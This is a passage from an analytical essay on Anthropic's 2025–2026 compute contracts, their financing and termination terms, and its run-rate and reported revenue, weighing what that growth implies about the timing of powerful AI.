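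The 2025 deals are better evidence that Anthropic believed its own timeline than most of the later ones. When it announced the $50 billion data center plan, it had less than $9 billion of annualized revenue and had not yet seen the customer demand of 2026. But its revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and just one more year at that rate would have made the plan affordable without powerful AI.

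### The deals of 2026

The investor blog inter.capital describes Amazon's April 2026 deal as up to five gigawatts of capacity and more than $100 billion over ten years. The contract requires $110 billion, or $11 billion a year. Amodei told Patel that a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so this would pay for about one gigawatt. Amazon's Trainium chips may be cheaper, but even at half the price, the required spending would cover only about two gigawatts. Anthropic therefore appears free to take much less than five.

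The same calculation gives about half a gigawatt for Microsoft's minimum and between 1.1 and 1.7 gigawatts for Google's. The three minimums total about $34 billion a year on average. Anthropic's annualized revenue in October was more than twice that, so the company could meet these contracts from existing sales.

The April agreement with Google and Broadcom is larger. Anthropic (2026) called it "our most significant compute commitment to date" in its announcement but gave no exact capacity. Inter.capital puts it at about 3.5 gigawatts, arriving from 2027 to 2031. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, attributed the purchase to the company's growth in customers and its wish to stay at the frontier of AI development. Rao did not mention powerful AI, but a company probably wouldn't do so when announcing a supply deal.

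The contract behind this announcement is probably a set of equipment leases from Broadcom. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) puts these leases at $161.2 billion. If they cover 3.5 gigawatts for five years, the rent is about $9 billion per gigawatt per year. That covers only the chips, not buildings or power, so it fits Amodei's price fairly well. Five years of rent is a heavy obligation, but it begins only as the equipment arrives.

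The SpaceX contract, by contrast, has a very large headline value but a short commitment. Willison (2026) quotes the original terms from SpaceX's stock market prospectus. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) got its total by adding up three years of these payments. Because of the notice clause, Anthropic was committed to only about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion.

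Anthropic and SpaceX enlarged the deal several times through October, to as much as $120.5 billion. Zinner reports that payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The enlarged agreements are a little more binding, because neither side can give notice to terminate until January 2027 on one and March 2027 on the other. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic could exit the first by early April and the second by the end of May. Even if Anthropic paid the full rate for both from December through May, it would pay $18.6 billion, less than a sixth of the $120.5 billion.

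SpaceX has a financial incentive to keep the arrangement going. Cape Fear Advisors notes that a single unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic.

### Smaller suppliers and conditional contracts

Many of Anthropic's other suppliers are much smaller than the cloud companies, and some have not yet raised the money to build what they have sold. Kahn's totals imply that Anthropic has agreed to spend about $85 billion with the two largest of these he mentions, Nscale and Lambda, which rent out data centers full of Nvidia chips. But $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment will end if Lambda does not secure a lease on its facility, and Nscale has promised only its best efforts to obtain financing. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Adding it Up* that a year of the Anthropic contract is worth about 23 times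 Nscale's annual revenue. Anthropic's commitment to the chip maker AMD also depends on pricing, financing and other terms.

There are several deals of around $10 billion:

- Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, has a contract worth about $11.6 billion over seven years. Akamai disclosed it, but Anthropic's prospectus does not name the company.
- CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, has a multi-year deal that press reports put at $6.8 billion. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found it in a CoreWeave press release but in none of CoreWeave's securities filings.
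- Volta, a seven-month-old startup, is to provide 133 megawatts in Norway for $10 billion over six years, by Forkast's account. This works out at $12.5 billion per gigawatt per year, in the middle of Amodei's range.

Anthropic also takes on much longer obligations for buildings and power, and the power contracts will outlast several generations of chips. The data center company TeraWulf has recorded a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky and will deliver the capacity during 2027 and 2028. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes other twenty-year arrangements with take-or-pay terms, annual price increases and uncapped fuel costs that Anthropic must cover.

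A twenty-year contract probably reflects lenders' requirements more than confidence about the distant future, since nobody will lend money for a gas plant or a grid connection without a customer who has promised to pay for decades. Under an approach it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic secures buildings early and puts off most spending on chips until it knows better what it needs. It can therefore reserve space for powerful AI without paying for all the hardware to run it.

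### The $900.9 billion total

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of the prospectus, appeared on October 26 with the total left blank. Reporters had to add up the individual deals, and their figures differed widely. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave the total on November 2, and the company raised it slightly in another amendment on November 10.

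| Published total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $389.9 billion | The same three, with Google at its earlier minimum, plus the SpaceX maximum |
| About $475 billion | The $389.9 billion plus other cloud suppliers, such as Nscale and Lambda |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of purchases plus the estimate for TPUs from 2028 to 2031 |
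| Up to $750 billion | The $475 billion plus chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, in the first amendment |
| $900.9 billion | The same, in the amendment of November 10 |

Kahn gives the total as "at least" $389.9 billion, but that includes $120.5 billion for SpaceX, which is the most Anthropic could pay it. His $475 billion figure includes the same $120.5 billion.

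It is less clear how Fortune reached $750 billion. Forlini reports five-year chip leases worth $125.2 billion. Adding these leases and the highest estimate for the later TPUs to $475 billion gives $750.2 billion. If Fortune calculated it this way, the figure includes an estimate that Anthropic leaves out of its own table of obligations.

Forlini dates her total of $417 billion in contracts to December 31, 2025, which can't be right if Global Data Center Hub's figures are correct. It reports that on that date Anthropic had $54.6 billion in minimum purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion in leases that had not begun. By June 30, 2026, the purchase commitments had risen to $265.6 billion and the leases to $321.4 billion, and agreements after June added about $245 billion more. These last three figures add up to about $832 billion, which may be the basis of Mowshowitz's rough total of $800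 billion, though Global Data Center Hub warns that they overlap.

Anthropic signed most of its contracts in 2026. At the end of 2025, it had about $105 billion of purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started, or nearly 12 times its annualized revenue. The $900.9 billion total is about 11 times its annualized revenue at the end of October. The comparison is rough because the later total may include some leases already under way, but commitments and revenue seem to have grown at about the same rate. A company with no view about powerful AI would have reached about the same total if it had always ordered 11 or 12 times its current annualized revenue.

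The first amendment's $895.4 billion total also includes $213.8 billion in commitments that are conditional or can already be terminated. Without them, the total is $681.6 billion.

The SpaceX agreements make even this smaller amount uncertain. According to Cape Fear Advisors, only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027. But SpaceX would charge $12.4 billion for June through September 2027, after Anthropic could have left, so the $213.8 billion excludes at least some of the SpaceX payments that Anthropic could avoid. Anthropic may have left them out because neither side could give notice yet. If the other $681.6 billion includes the whole SpaceX maximum, Anthropic could still avoid about $90 billion of it, and the firm total would be about $590 billion. Either way, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the headline total is hard to get out of.

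Anthropic's table of obligations excludes the additional TPUs for 2028 to 2031. If the $900.9 billion total also excludes them, Anthropic's commitments already exceed $1 trillion.

### Suppliers as shareholders and guarantors

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Other companies borrow to build its data centers and buy its chips, and they repay the loans with Anthropic's rent. Lenders have little history for judging whether Anthropic will keep paying, so larger companies have promised to absorb part of the losses if it doesn't.

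Epoch AI describes how the first $34.5 billion of TPUs were financed. Investors led by Apollo, a private investment firm, lend to a company set up solely to buy the chips as they arrive and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. Broadcom then pays the senior lenders whatever they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

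That promise covers $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without it, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. The difference gives a rough idea of how lenders saw the risk. If they expected to lose everything in a default, the extra 2.75 percentage points would compensate them for about a 2.5% chance of default each year, or 12% over five years. The chance would be higher if they expected to recover some of their money, and lower if part of the extra interest was a reward for taking risk. These investors thought Anthropic would probably keep paying its rent, which doesn't require powerful AI.

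Google plays a similar part at the five data center sites. Developers borrow to build the data centers, Fluidstack rents them, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the lenders' losses. At Lake Mariner, one of TeraWulf's sites, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease. It received rights to TeraWulf shares in return. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be what limits the growth of AI computing in the near term.

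Broadcom has also agreed to let Anthropic put off paying some of its rent by accepting up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The interest is 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues the debt during a "breach period" under the agreement. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of rent left unpaid for five years at 9% would grow to about $1.56 billion. Putting off rent would help Anthropic if its revenue arrived a year late, but would leave it worse off if the revenue never came.

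Several suppliers also own part of Anthropic. Amazon has invested $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), and valued its holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September. Google bought about $10 billion of shares in March 2026 alone. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion.

The cloud minimums may therefore be less binding in practice than their terms suggest. Amazon's holdings in Anthropic are worth more than twice everything Anthropic has promised to spend with it, so Amazon would endanger its own money by forcing Anthropic into bankruptcy over a shortfall of a few billion dollars. It would probably agree to a delay. The investors who financed the chips have less reason to be patient, since they can't expect much more than their interest however well Anthropic does.

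Google and Amazon have promised Anthropic more financing, but on terms that make it less useful in a crisis. Google will provide up to $20 billion through 2030 if Anthropic meets conditions that include revenue targets. It can defer some of that money if Anthropic misses them, so Anthropic could lose access to it when late revenue makes it most needed. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as new computing capacity arrives.

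Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had $587 billion of purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started, while its customers had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic therefore carries most of the risk that demand will fall, and its suppliers and their lenders would bear much of the remaining loss if it failed. They can take that risk without believing Anthropic's forecast, because Broadcom and Google sell more chips with every deal and most of the lenders rely on those two companies' credit.

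### Start dates and the forecast window

Little of the capacity in these contracts will be running by spring 2027, when the forecast window closes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives Anthropic's capacity as 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. OpenAI's estimates are lower, at 3 to 4 gigawatts for 2026 and 7 to 8 for 2027. Even on Parekh's higher figures, Anthropic would have only about a third of its 2028 capacity by the end of 2026. Anthropic projected in 2025 that training a single frontier model would need 5 gigawatts by 2027, as much as Parekh gives for its entire 2026 capacity, and it has to serve its customers from the same hardware.

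The Google and Amazon minimums began in spring 2026, and Microsoft's began in November. SpaceX's full capacity is due in December. But the capacity from the April deal with Google and Broadcom starts arriving in 2027, and the leases that had not begun by June start at various dates through 2028. The additional TPUs will start arriving in 2028, after the window ends.

Anthropic contracts for most of its compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to Global Data Center Hub. To have capacity by spring 2027, it would have had to sign between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The $105 billion it had committed by the end of 2025 was early enough, but is less than an eighth of the present total. Some contracts from early 2026 were also early enough, but most from the second half of the year were too late to provide compute within the forecast window.

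SpaceX is the main exception, because it had already built data centers it could rent out immediately. Anthropic got that capacity within weeks of a shortage it had not planned for, so the deal is better evidence of demand in 2026 than of any forecast for 2027. The right to cancel begins between January and March 2027, as the window is closing. Anthropic could then drop some of its most expensive compute if demand disappointed, whether or not it had the forecast in mind when it agreed to those dates.

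The later start dates are not evidence that Anthropic's leaders are insincere. Someone who expected a "country of geniuses" in early 2027 would want a lot of hardware afterwards to run millions of copies. Someone who expected only that sales of Claude would keep growing would also want a lot of hardware then.

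## Run-rate revenue and the record of growth

Anthropic's compute commitments have stayed at about 11 or 12 times its annualized revenue, so whether it can afford them depends on how fast that revenue grows. Headlines usually quote run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. This measure is useful for a company that changes so quickly, but Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion is more than it has ever taken in over a year. Its revenue in the twelve months to the end of September 2026 was about $35 billion.

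### How Anthropic calculates the run rate

Anthropic charges some customers for what they use and others a subscription. It scales up the two kinds of income separately:

run-rate revenue = usage fees from the last 28 days × 13 + monthly subscription fees × 12

The run-rate formula uses thirteen periods of 28 days, which make 364 days, almost exactly a year. Willison (2026) quoted it in May from Reuters Breakingviews, which had it from an unnamed person familiar with the matter. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) gives the same formula in an account of the November prospectus. The definition matters because, as Augment pointed out, some companies annualize their bookings (the orders they have taken) and call the result a run rate.

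Reported revenue is what a company earned in a period under accounting rules. When sales are rising, the run rate is higher than reported revenue scaled up to a year, because the run rate reflects only the latest few weeks. Suppose a company sells $1 billion in the first month of a quarter, $2 billion in the second and $4 billion in the third. Its reported revenue is $7 billion, which would be $28 billion over a year, but its run rate at the end of the quarter is about $48 billion.

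The gap at Anthropic is smaller. It reported $16.956 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $67.8 billion annualized, and a run rate of $81 billion on October 31. Ehsan calculates that the run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September. About $10 billion of the gap therefore comes from growth in October, and the other $3 billion from growth within the quarter.

Multiplying by 13 also magnifies the effect of an unusual month. If customers spent $500 million on one-off projects within the 28 days, the run rate would rise by $6.5 billion, even though that spending would not recur. October's $10 billion increase required only about $800 million of extra sales over four weeks. Anthropic cautions in the prospectus that holidays can affect the figure, and that it may include charges to customers later found to have broken the company's usage policies. Anthropic also describes the run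 rate as an internal figure that nobody outside the company has verified, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

### The two series

The right-hand column of this table shows what the run rate would have been if it had grown from $9 billion at a steady tenfold a year.

| Date | Run rate ($ billion) | Steady tenfold growth ($ billion) |
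|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 0.1 | |
| End of 2024 | 1 | |
| July 2025 | 4 | |
| End of 2025 | About 9 | 9 |
| February 2026 | 14 | 12 |
| Early April 2026 | 30 | 16 |
| Late May 2026 | 47 | 23 |
| Late July 2026 | 65 | 34 |
| End of September 2026 | About 71 | 51 |
| End of October 2026 | 81 | 61 |

Amodei gave Patel the figures for 2023 and 2024, and the July 2025 figure comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Amodei called his figures revenue, but they must be run rates, because Anthropic's reported revenue was much lower. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, which implies about $0.38 billion in 2024.

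| Period | Reported revenue ($ billion) | Growth on the previous period | Growth over a year at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 0.38 | | |
| 2025 | Nearly 4.6 | 12-fold | 12-fold |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.4 | | |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | About 2.1 | Almost 50% | About 5-fold |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | About 130% | Roughly 30-fold |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 144% | 36-fold |
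| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 47% | 4.6-fold |

Anthropic's revenue for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the year's total minus third-quarter revenue and the $1.16 billion that Rijo (2026) gives for the first half in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Because the total is given only as "nearly" $4.6 billion, the growth rates for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 could be off by a few percentage points.

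The two measures of revenue should have a predictable relationship. If sales grow smoothly by a factor of ten in a year, then

revenue earned in the year = run rate at the end of the year × (1 − 1/10) / ln 10

which comes to 39% of the final run rate. In 2024 Anthropic earned about 38% of its final run rate, almost exactly what steady tenfold growth would produce. In 2025 it earned about half, because sales rose early and growth had slowed by the last quarter.

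Reported revenue is also a check on individual run rates. February's run rate of $14 billion is about $1.2 billion a month. If Anthropic earned about $1 billion in January and $1.3 billion in February, it must have earned $2.4 billion in March to reach its total for the quarter. That is $29 billion a year, close to the $30 billion run rate for early April. The late July run rate also looks right. Anthropic earned an average of $5.65 billion a month in the third quarter, and the September run rate is about $5.9 billion a month, 5% above that average. Steady growth would put July about 5% below the average, at a run rate of about $65 billion.

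The prospectus does not support a September press report that put the run rate above $100 billion, since even the October figure is almost $20 billion lower. At the reported rate, Anthropic would have earned more than $8.3 billion in September, leaving at most $8.6 billion for July and August together. Sales would have had to stall for two months and then nearly double.

### The tenfold test

Growing tenfold in a year means growing about 21% a month, or 78% a quarter. Amodei used this pattern to explain why it would be dangerous to count on it, but he also said that Anthropic had grown at that rate for three years.

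2026 looks likely to be a fourth. The run rate rose ninefold in ten months, and would reach $90 billion by the end of December if it grew by a little over 5% in each of the last two months. If October's pace of 14% a month continued, it would reach about $105 billion. Christmas falls in the last 28 days of the year and could lower the final figure, but it would also have affected the figure for the end of 2025.

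Reported revenue leads to the same conclusion. Ten times the 2025 total is about $46 billion, and Anthropic had earned $33.2 billion by the end of September. Even if sales stayed at October's level, the company would have passed $46 billion around the end of November.

But nearly all of this growth came in the first seven months. In May the run rate was twice what steady tenfold annual growth would have produced, but by the end of October it was only about a third above that path. October's 14% growth looks like a recovery after a slow summer, though it is still well short of the 21% a month needed for tenfold annual growth. A year of growth at 14% a month would multiply revenue by a little less than five.

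The slowdown was also sharper than it appears from the third quarter's 47% growth. That figure compares average sales in July through September with those in April through June, so it includes a lot of growth from May, June and July. Between late July and the end of October, the run rate rose by only 25%, a pace of about 2.4-fold a year.

Amodei's annualized "80x" also depends on the choice of measure. The run rate slightly more than tripled between the end of 2025 and early April, but reported revenue grew only about 2.3-fold in the first quarter, which annualizes to about 30x.

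One slow quarter doesn't establish a new trend. Revenue also grew by almost 50% in the last quarter of 2025, then more than doubled in each of the next two quarters. Anthropic's growth seems to come in bursts, so any single quarter's growth rate is a poor basis for predicting the next year.

The range of plausible outcomes is therefore very wide. From $90 billion at the end of 2026, the run rate would reach $900 billion a year later with another tenfold increase, about $415 billion at the third quarter's pace, and about $215 billion at the pace since late July. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was buying enough compute for hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue, so even the slowest pace would just about reach the range he had planned for.

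### Explanations for the slower summer

The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* describes an October briefing where Rao and other executives tried to reassure major investors about the slower growth. People outside the company have offered several explanations for the slowdown.

Mowshowitz mainly blames the slowdown on Anthropic's models, which he says had become less good in practice relative to their competitors. By his account, customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus, Claude Fable had data retention issues, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and October's figure, published two weeks later, supports him. If he is right, the slowdown reflects Anthropic's position among AI companies more than demand for AI as a whole.

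Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons. The 2025 figures give little support for this, since Anthropic earned more in that year's third quarter than in the whole first half. But very fast growth could have hidden a seasonal dip, and one would expect customers to return in October.

Price cuts explain a small part of the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. With that $600 million, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, still far below the previous quarter's 144%. The true effect is probably smaller, because some customers would have used less at the old prices. Nolan suggests that Anthropic may have lowered prices because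 competitors did, in which case the pressure could continue.

The saturation Williams warned of would be more worrying. A $10 billion increase in October is hard to reconcile with a saturated market, but it is only one month. Programmers could also be close to using as much Claude as they want while other professions are just starting, and the total would not show this.

Anthropic may also have lacked the computing capacity to sell more. Most companies using Claude were still running into limits in Futurum's November survey, and a company with too few customers would have had little reason to buy $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter. But Anthropic had signed for some of that capacity in the spring, before growth slowed, and may have used part of it for research.

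These explanations can all be partly true, and the published figures don't distinguish between them. The explanations have different implications for 2027, because new data centers would fix a shortage of chips and a better model would win back customers, but neither would do much about saturation.

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that "we do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates," as MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports, and it did not promise that revenue would grow at all. Ehsan notes a similar warning that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply. Companies selling shares routinely include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, and growth would slow at almost any company whose sales had just grown thirteenfold, so the warnings reveal little about what Anthropic's leaders privately expect.

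### Customers and usage

More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to the end of September, up from more than 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them spent at least $1 million, and about 250 at least $10 million.

Many of the 11,000 large customers Anthropic added were probably small customers who began to spend more. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure usually compares what a group of customers spends now with what it spent a year earlier, and counts those who left as spending nothing. At that rate, a typical customer who spent $12,000 a year earlier would now spend $108,000 and count as a large customer.

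Third-quarter revenue was about 12.3 times what it had been a year earlier. If the 900% applies to all customers and roughly the same period, those who were already paying in 2025 account for nearly three-quarters of current revenue, so growth has come mostly from existing customers using Claude for more work. This is a good sign for the product, but no group of customers can increase its spending ninefold every year for long.

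Most of the revenue comes from usage fees and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch. Customers pay usage fees by the token, a small unit of the text or other data that a model processes. These fees let revenue rise very quickly, because a company that uses Claude for a new task immediately pays more, without signing a new contract. Ehsan points out that this revenue can also fall as fast as it rose.

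### Profits and losses

In 2025 Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion, or about $1.75 for every dollar of revenue, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. In the first nine months of 2026, the company lost $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, or about four cents per dollar.

| Quarter of 2026 | Operating profit or loss ($ million) | As a share of revenue |
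|---|---|---|
| First | About −1,670 | −35% |
| Second | +974 | +8% |
| Third | −567 | −3% |

Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to the $5 billion of short-term compute and to $2 billion of charges for a program that matches employees' charitable donations. The donation charges involved no cash payment in the quarter, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The loss therefore does not show that customers no longer cover the cost of running the company.

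Nolan reports that the adjusted operating margin, which excludes employees' stock-based pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. Adjusted operating profit still rose slightly, to about $2.5 billion, because revenue was much higher.

Some headlines reported far larger losses. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements. Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that can convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The adjustment mostly reflects how highly investors value Anthropic, and it used none of the money the company needs to pay for compute.

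Over a longer period, revenue has grown much faster than spending on compute. MarketWatch reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1,127% higher than a year earlier, while its spending on compute and other infrastructure was 382% higher. Revenue per dollar of that spending was therefore about two and a half times what it had been a year earlier.

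## Whether revenue growth says anything about when powerful AI arrives

Fast revenue growth is evidence that powerful AI is near only if customers' payments track what AI can do. The argument has four steps:

1. Customers pay for Claude because it does work they value.
2. Their payments are growing several-fold a year.
3. The range of work AI can do must therefore be growing about as fast.
4. At that rate it will soon include nearly everything a top expert does at a computer, which is most of what Anthropic means by powerful AI.

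The first step is mostly true, although some customers are probably still experimenting. The second is true, since Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in ten months despite a slow summer. The third is much weaker. If a company's programmers go from using Claude one hour a day to eight, the company pays roughly eight times as much, but the kinds of work Claude can do may not have changed.

The last step can also become circular. Some people extend the revenue curve to trillions of dollars and argue that only powerful AI could earn that much. But anyone who doubts that powerful AI is near has the same reason to doubt that revenue will grow that large. The argument is stronger when it is about how fast revenue grows. Models slightly better than today's might earn trillions after businesses had spent a decade building products around them, but would be much less likely to do so in two years.

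### The diffusion lag

The diffusion lag is the delay between when an AI system can do some work and when customers pay for that work at scale. Amodei described two fast exponential curves to Patel, one for the models' capability and another, "downstream of that", for their spread through the economy. He expected AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly.

His example was Claude Code, which a programmer working alone can start using right away. At a large company, lawyers and security staff first have to approve it, executives have to be persuaded that it is worth perhaps $50 million, and managers have to plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Startups therefore adopt it many months earlier, even though the product is the same.

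Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do the job. He argued that companies hire people all the time, and AI should be easier to take on than a person. It can read a company's files and messages in minutes, and an employer that has vetted one copy can hire more copies. Amodei answered that the delays in adoption are real and don't come only from the models' limitations.

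Amodei's account fits today's products well, but Patel's objection gets stronger as AI improves. Powerful AI could do much of the tedious work of adoption, such as rewriting old software or preparing a security review. Amodei thought trillions in revenue might take one or two years to follow the arrival of the country of geniuses. He allowed that it could take five, though he was skeptical. If customers were still holding back five years after a system was said to meet the definition of powerful AI, it would be more likely that the system didn't meet it.

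A simple model shows how the lag affects the evidence. Let *P*(*t*) be the annual revenue that the models of date *t* would earn if customers had fully adopted them, and let *L* be the lag in years. Actual revenue is then

*R*(*t*) = *P*(*t* − *L*)

With a constant lag of one year, revenue in October 2026 would reflect what AI could do in October 2025. If *P* grows fourfold a year, so does revenue, though it stays at a quarter of what the current models could eventually earn. But if the lag shrinks from twelve months to six over a year, revenue that year reflects eighteen months of progress and grows by a factor of 4^1.5, or 8. Someone who saw only the revenue would think the models were improving much faster than they were.

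*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) makes a related distinction between growth from progress and growth from diffusion. Growth from diffusion slows after a few years, once most people who want the product have it, while growth from progress can continue as long as the models improve. The paper argues that revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while even if progress stopped tomorrow, so a year of strong growth doesn't show that the models improved that year.

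### Amodei's revenue scenario

Amodei found it hard to see how revenue would not reach trillions of dollars before 2030, apparently referring to the whole AI industry. In the slowest scenario he considered plausible, revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions by 2028, the "country of geniuses" arrives that year, and revenue takes two more years to reach the trillions. He suspected it would happen sooner.

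Revenue is already well ahead of this slow path. You and Bye put Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue at $105 billion a year in August 2026, and cite an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion. The industry has reached, or nearly reached, the level Amodei gave for 2028 without powerful AI. It could grow from $200 billion to $2 trillion by the end of 2029 by doubling every year, which would be a sharp slowdown from its current growth. The slow scenario relied on the country of geniuses to raise revenue into the trillions, but revenue may now reach that level without it.

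Amodei did not think trillions in revenue required the full "country of geniuses". When Patel asked about AI that couldn't learn on the job, Amodei said that existing methods might leave gaps but were enough "to generate trillions of dollars of revenue". If he is right, even the trillions in revenue he predicted for 2030 would not show that powerful AI had arrived.

Some observations would still contradict parts of his account:

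- Industry revenue below $1 trillion at the end of 2029 would contradict the prediction about trillions. It would not reveal whether the technology was late or the customers were slow.
- Amodei expected powerful AI to be compelling enough for revenue to grow three- to fivefold a year, or even tenfold, from a base of hundreds of billions. If a system plainly met the definition and sales then only doubled each year, he would have been wrong about demand.
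- If models kept improving quickly for several years while revenue stayed near its present level, adoption would not be a second fast curve.

None of these tests can be completed before the forecast window closes in spring 2027. Low revenue in 2027 wouldn't contradict the forecast, because Amodei allows a year or two between powerful AI and the revenue from it.

### Market share, capacity and price

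Anthropic started 2026 well behind OpenAI in revenue, so some of its growth came from gaining market share. According to You and Bye's figures, Anthropic had about $9 billion of the two companies' $30 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2025, or 30%. By August it had about $65 billion of $105 billion, or 62%.

growth in Anthropic's revenue (7.2×) = growth in combined revenue (3.5×) × growth in Anthropic's share (2.1×)

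If Anthropic had kept its 30% share, its run rate in August would have been about $32 billion. This estimate is rough because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own cut. Anthropic may also have found customers that OpenAI would never have had. Still, the two companies' combined revenue is a better guide to what AI in general can do than Anthropic's revenue alone, and it grew about half as much.

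According to You and Bye, the two companies' combined revenue roughly tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and was growing at an annual rate of 7.5-fold in 2026. Customers switching between the two companies can't explain that acceleration.

Capacity also limits what Anthropic can sell. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. When demand exceeds capacity, Anthropic can raise revenue without changing its models, either by adding a data center or by moving chips from research to serving customers. Serving customers took only about a fifth of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Doubling that share would have let Anthropic sell roughly twice as much Claude with the same chips and models, provided customers wanted that much.

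Whether a price cut raises or lowers revenue depends on how much more customers buy. If the price of a task falls by two-thirds and customers buy five times as many tasks, revenue rises by 67%. If they buy only twice as many, it falls by a third. AI does more work in both cases. Because Anthropic cut prices in the third quarter, its revenue grew more slowly than use did.

Competition also makes revenue a less reliable sign of capability. Patel pointed out that the quality of the alternatives limits the profit an AI company can make on a model. A reader of forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a small research group, drew the natural conclusion that capability could rise without limit while competition held revenue down. Amodei expects three or four companies to sell noticeably different models, as in cloud computing, which would keep profits above zero. Even then, revenue would partly measure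 a company's lead over its competitors. Three companies with equally good powerful AI might each charge less for a task than a single company with a much worse model.

### Concentration in coding

You and Bye suggest that the surge of 2026 may be temporary. They attribute it to coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, becoming good enough for serious use around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. OpenAI had a similar surge after ChatGPT came out. Its revenue was about $28 million in 2022, passed $1 billion a year in 2023, and then only tripled in 2024. A long record of growth can consist of several such jumps, and nobody knows how many are left. The next ones could come from large projects or from office work outside programming.

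If this explanation is right, the diffusion lag for coding was only a few months, because Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Other professions may well take longer. Patel argued that programming is unusually easy for AI because the code itself records most of what a new worker has to learn. A video editor spends months learning an employer's taste, and little of that is written down.

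Coding revenue is also evidence about the part of the forecast that Amodei doubted least. He told Patel that he was very confident about tasks whose results can be checked, and expected AI to handle programming from end to end within one or two years. Even over ten years, he had some doubt about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. He was almost certain that AI would learn to do this work too, since skills already carry over to it from tasks that can be checked. But the definition of powerful AI requires both kinds of work, and more coding revenue is poor evidence of how far those skills carry over.

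### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion in August 2026. In December, Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the figure was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI said it was growing rapidly.

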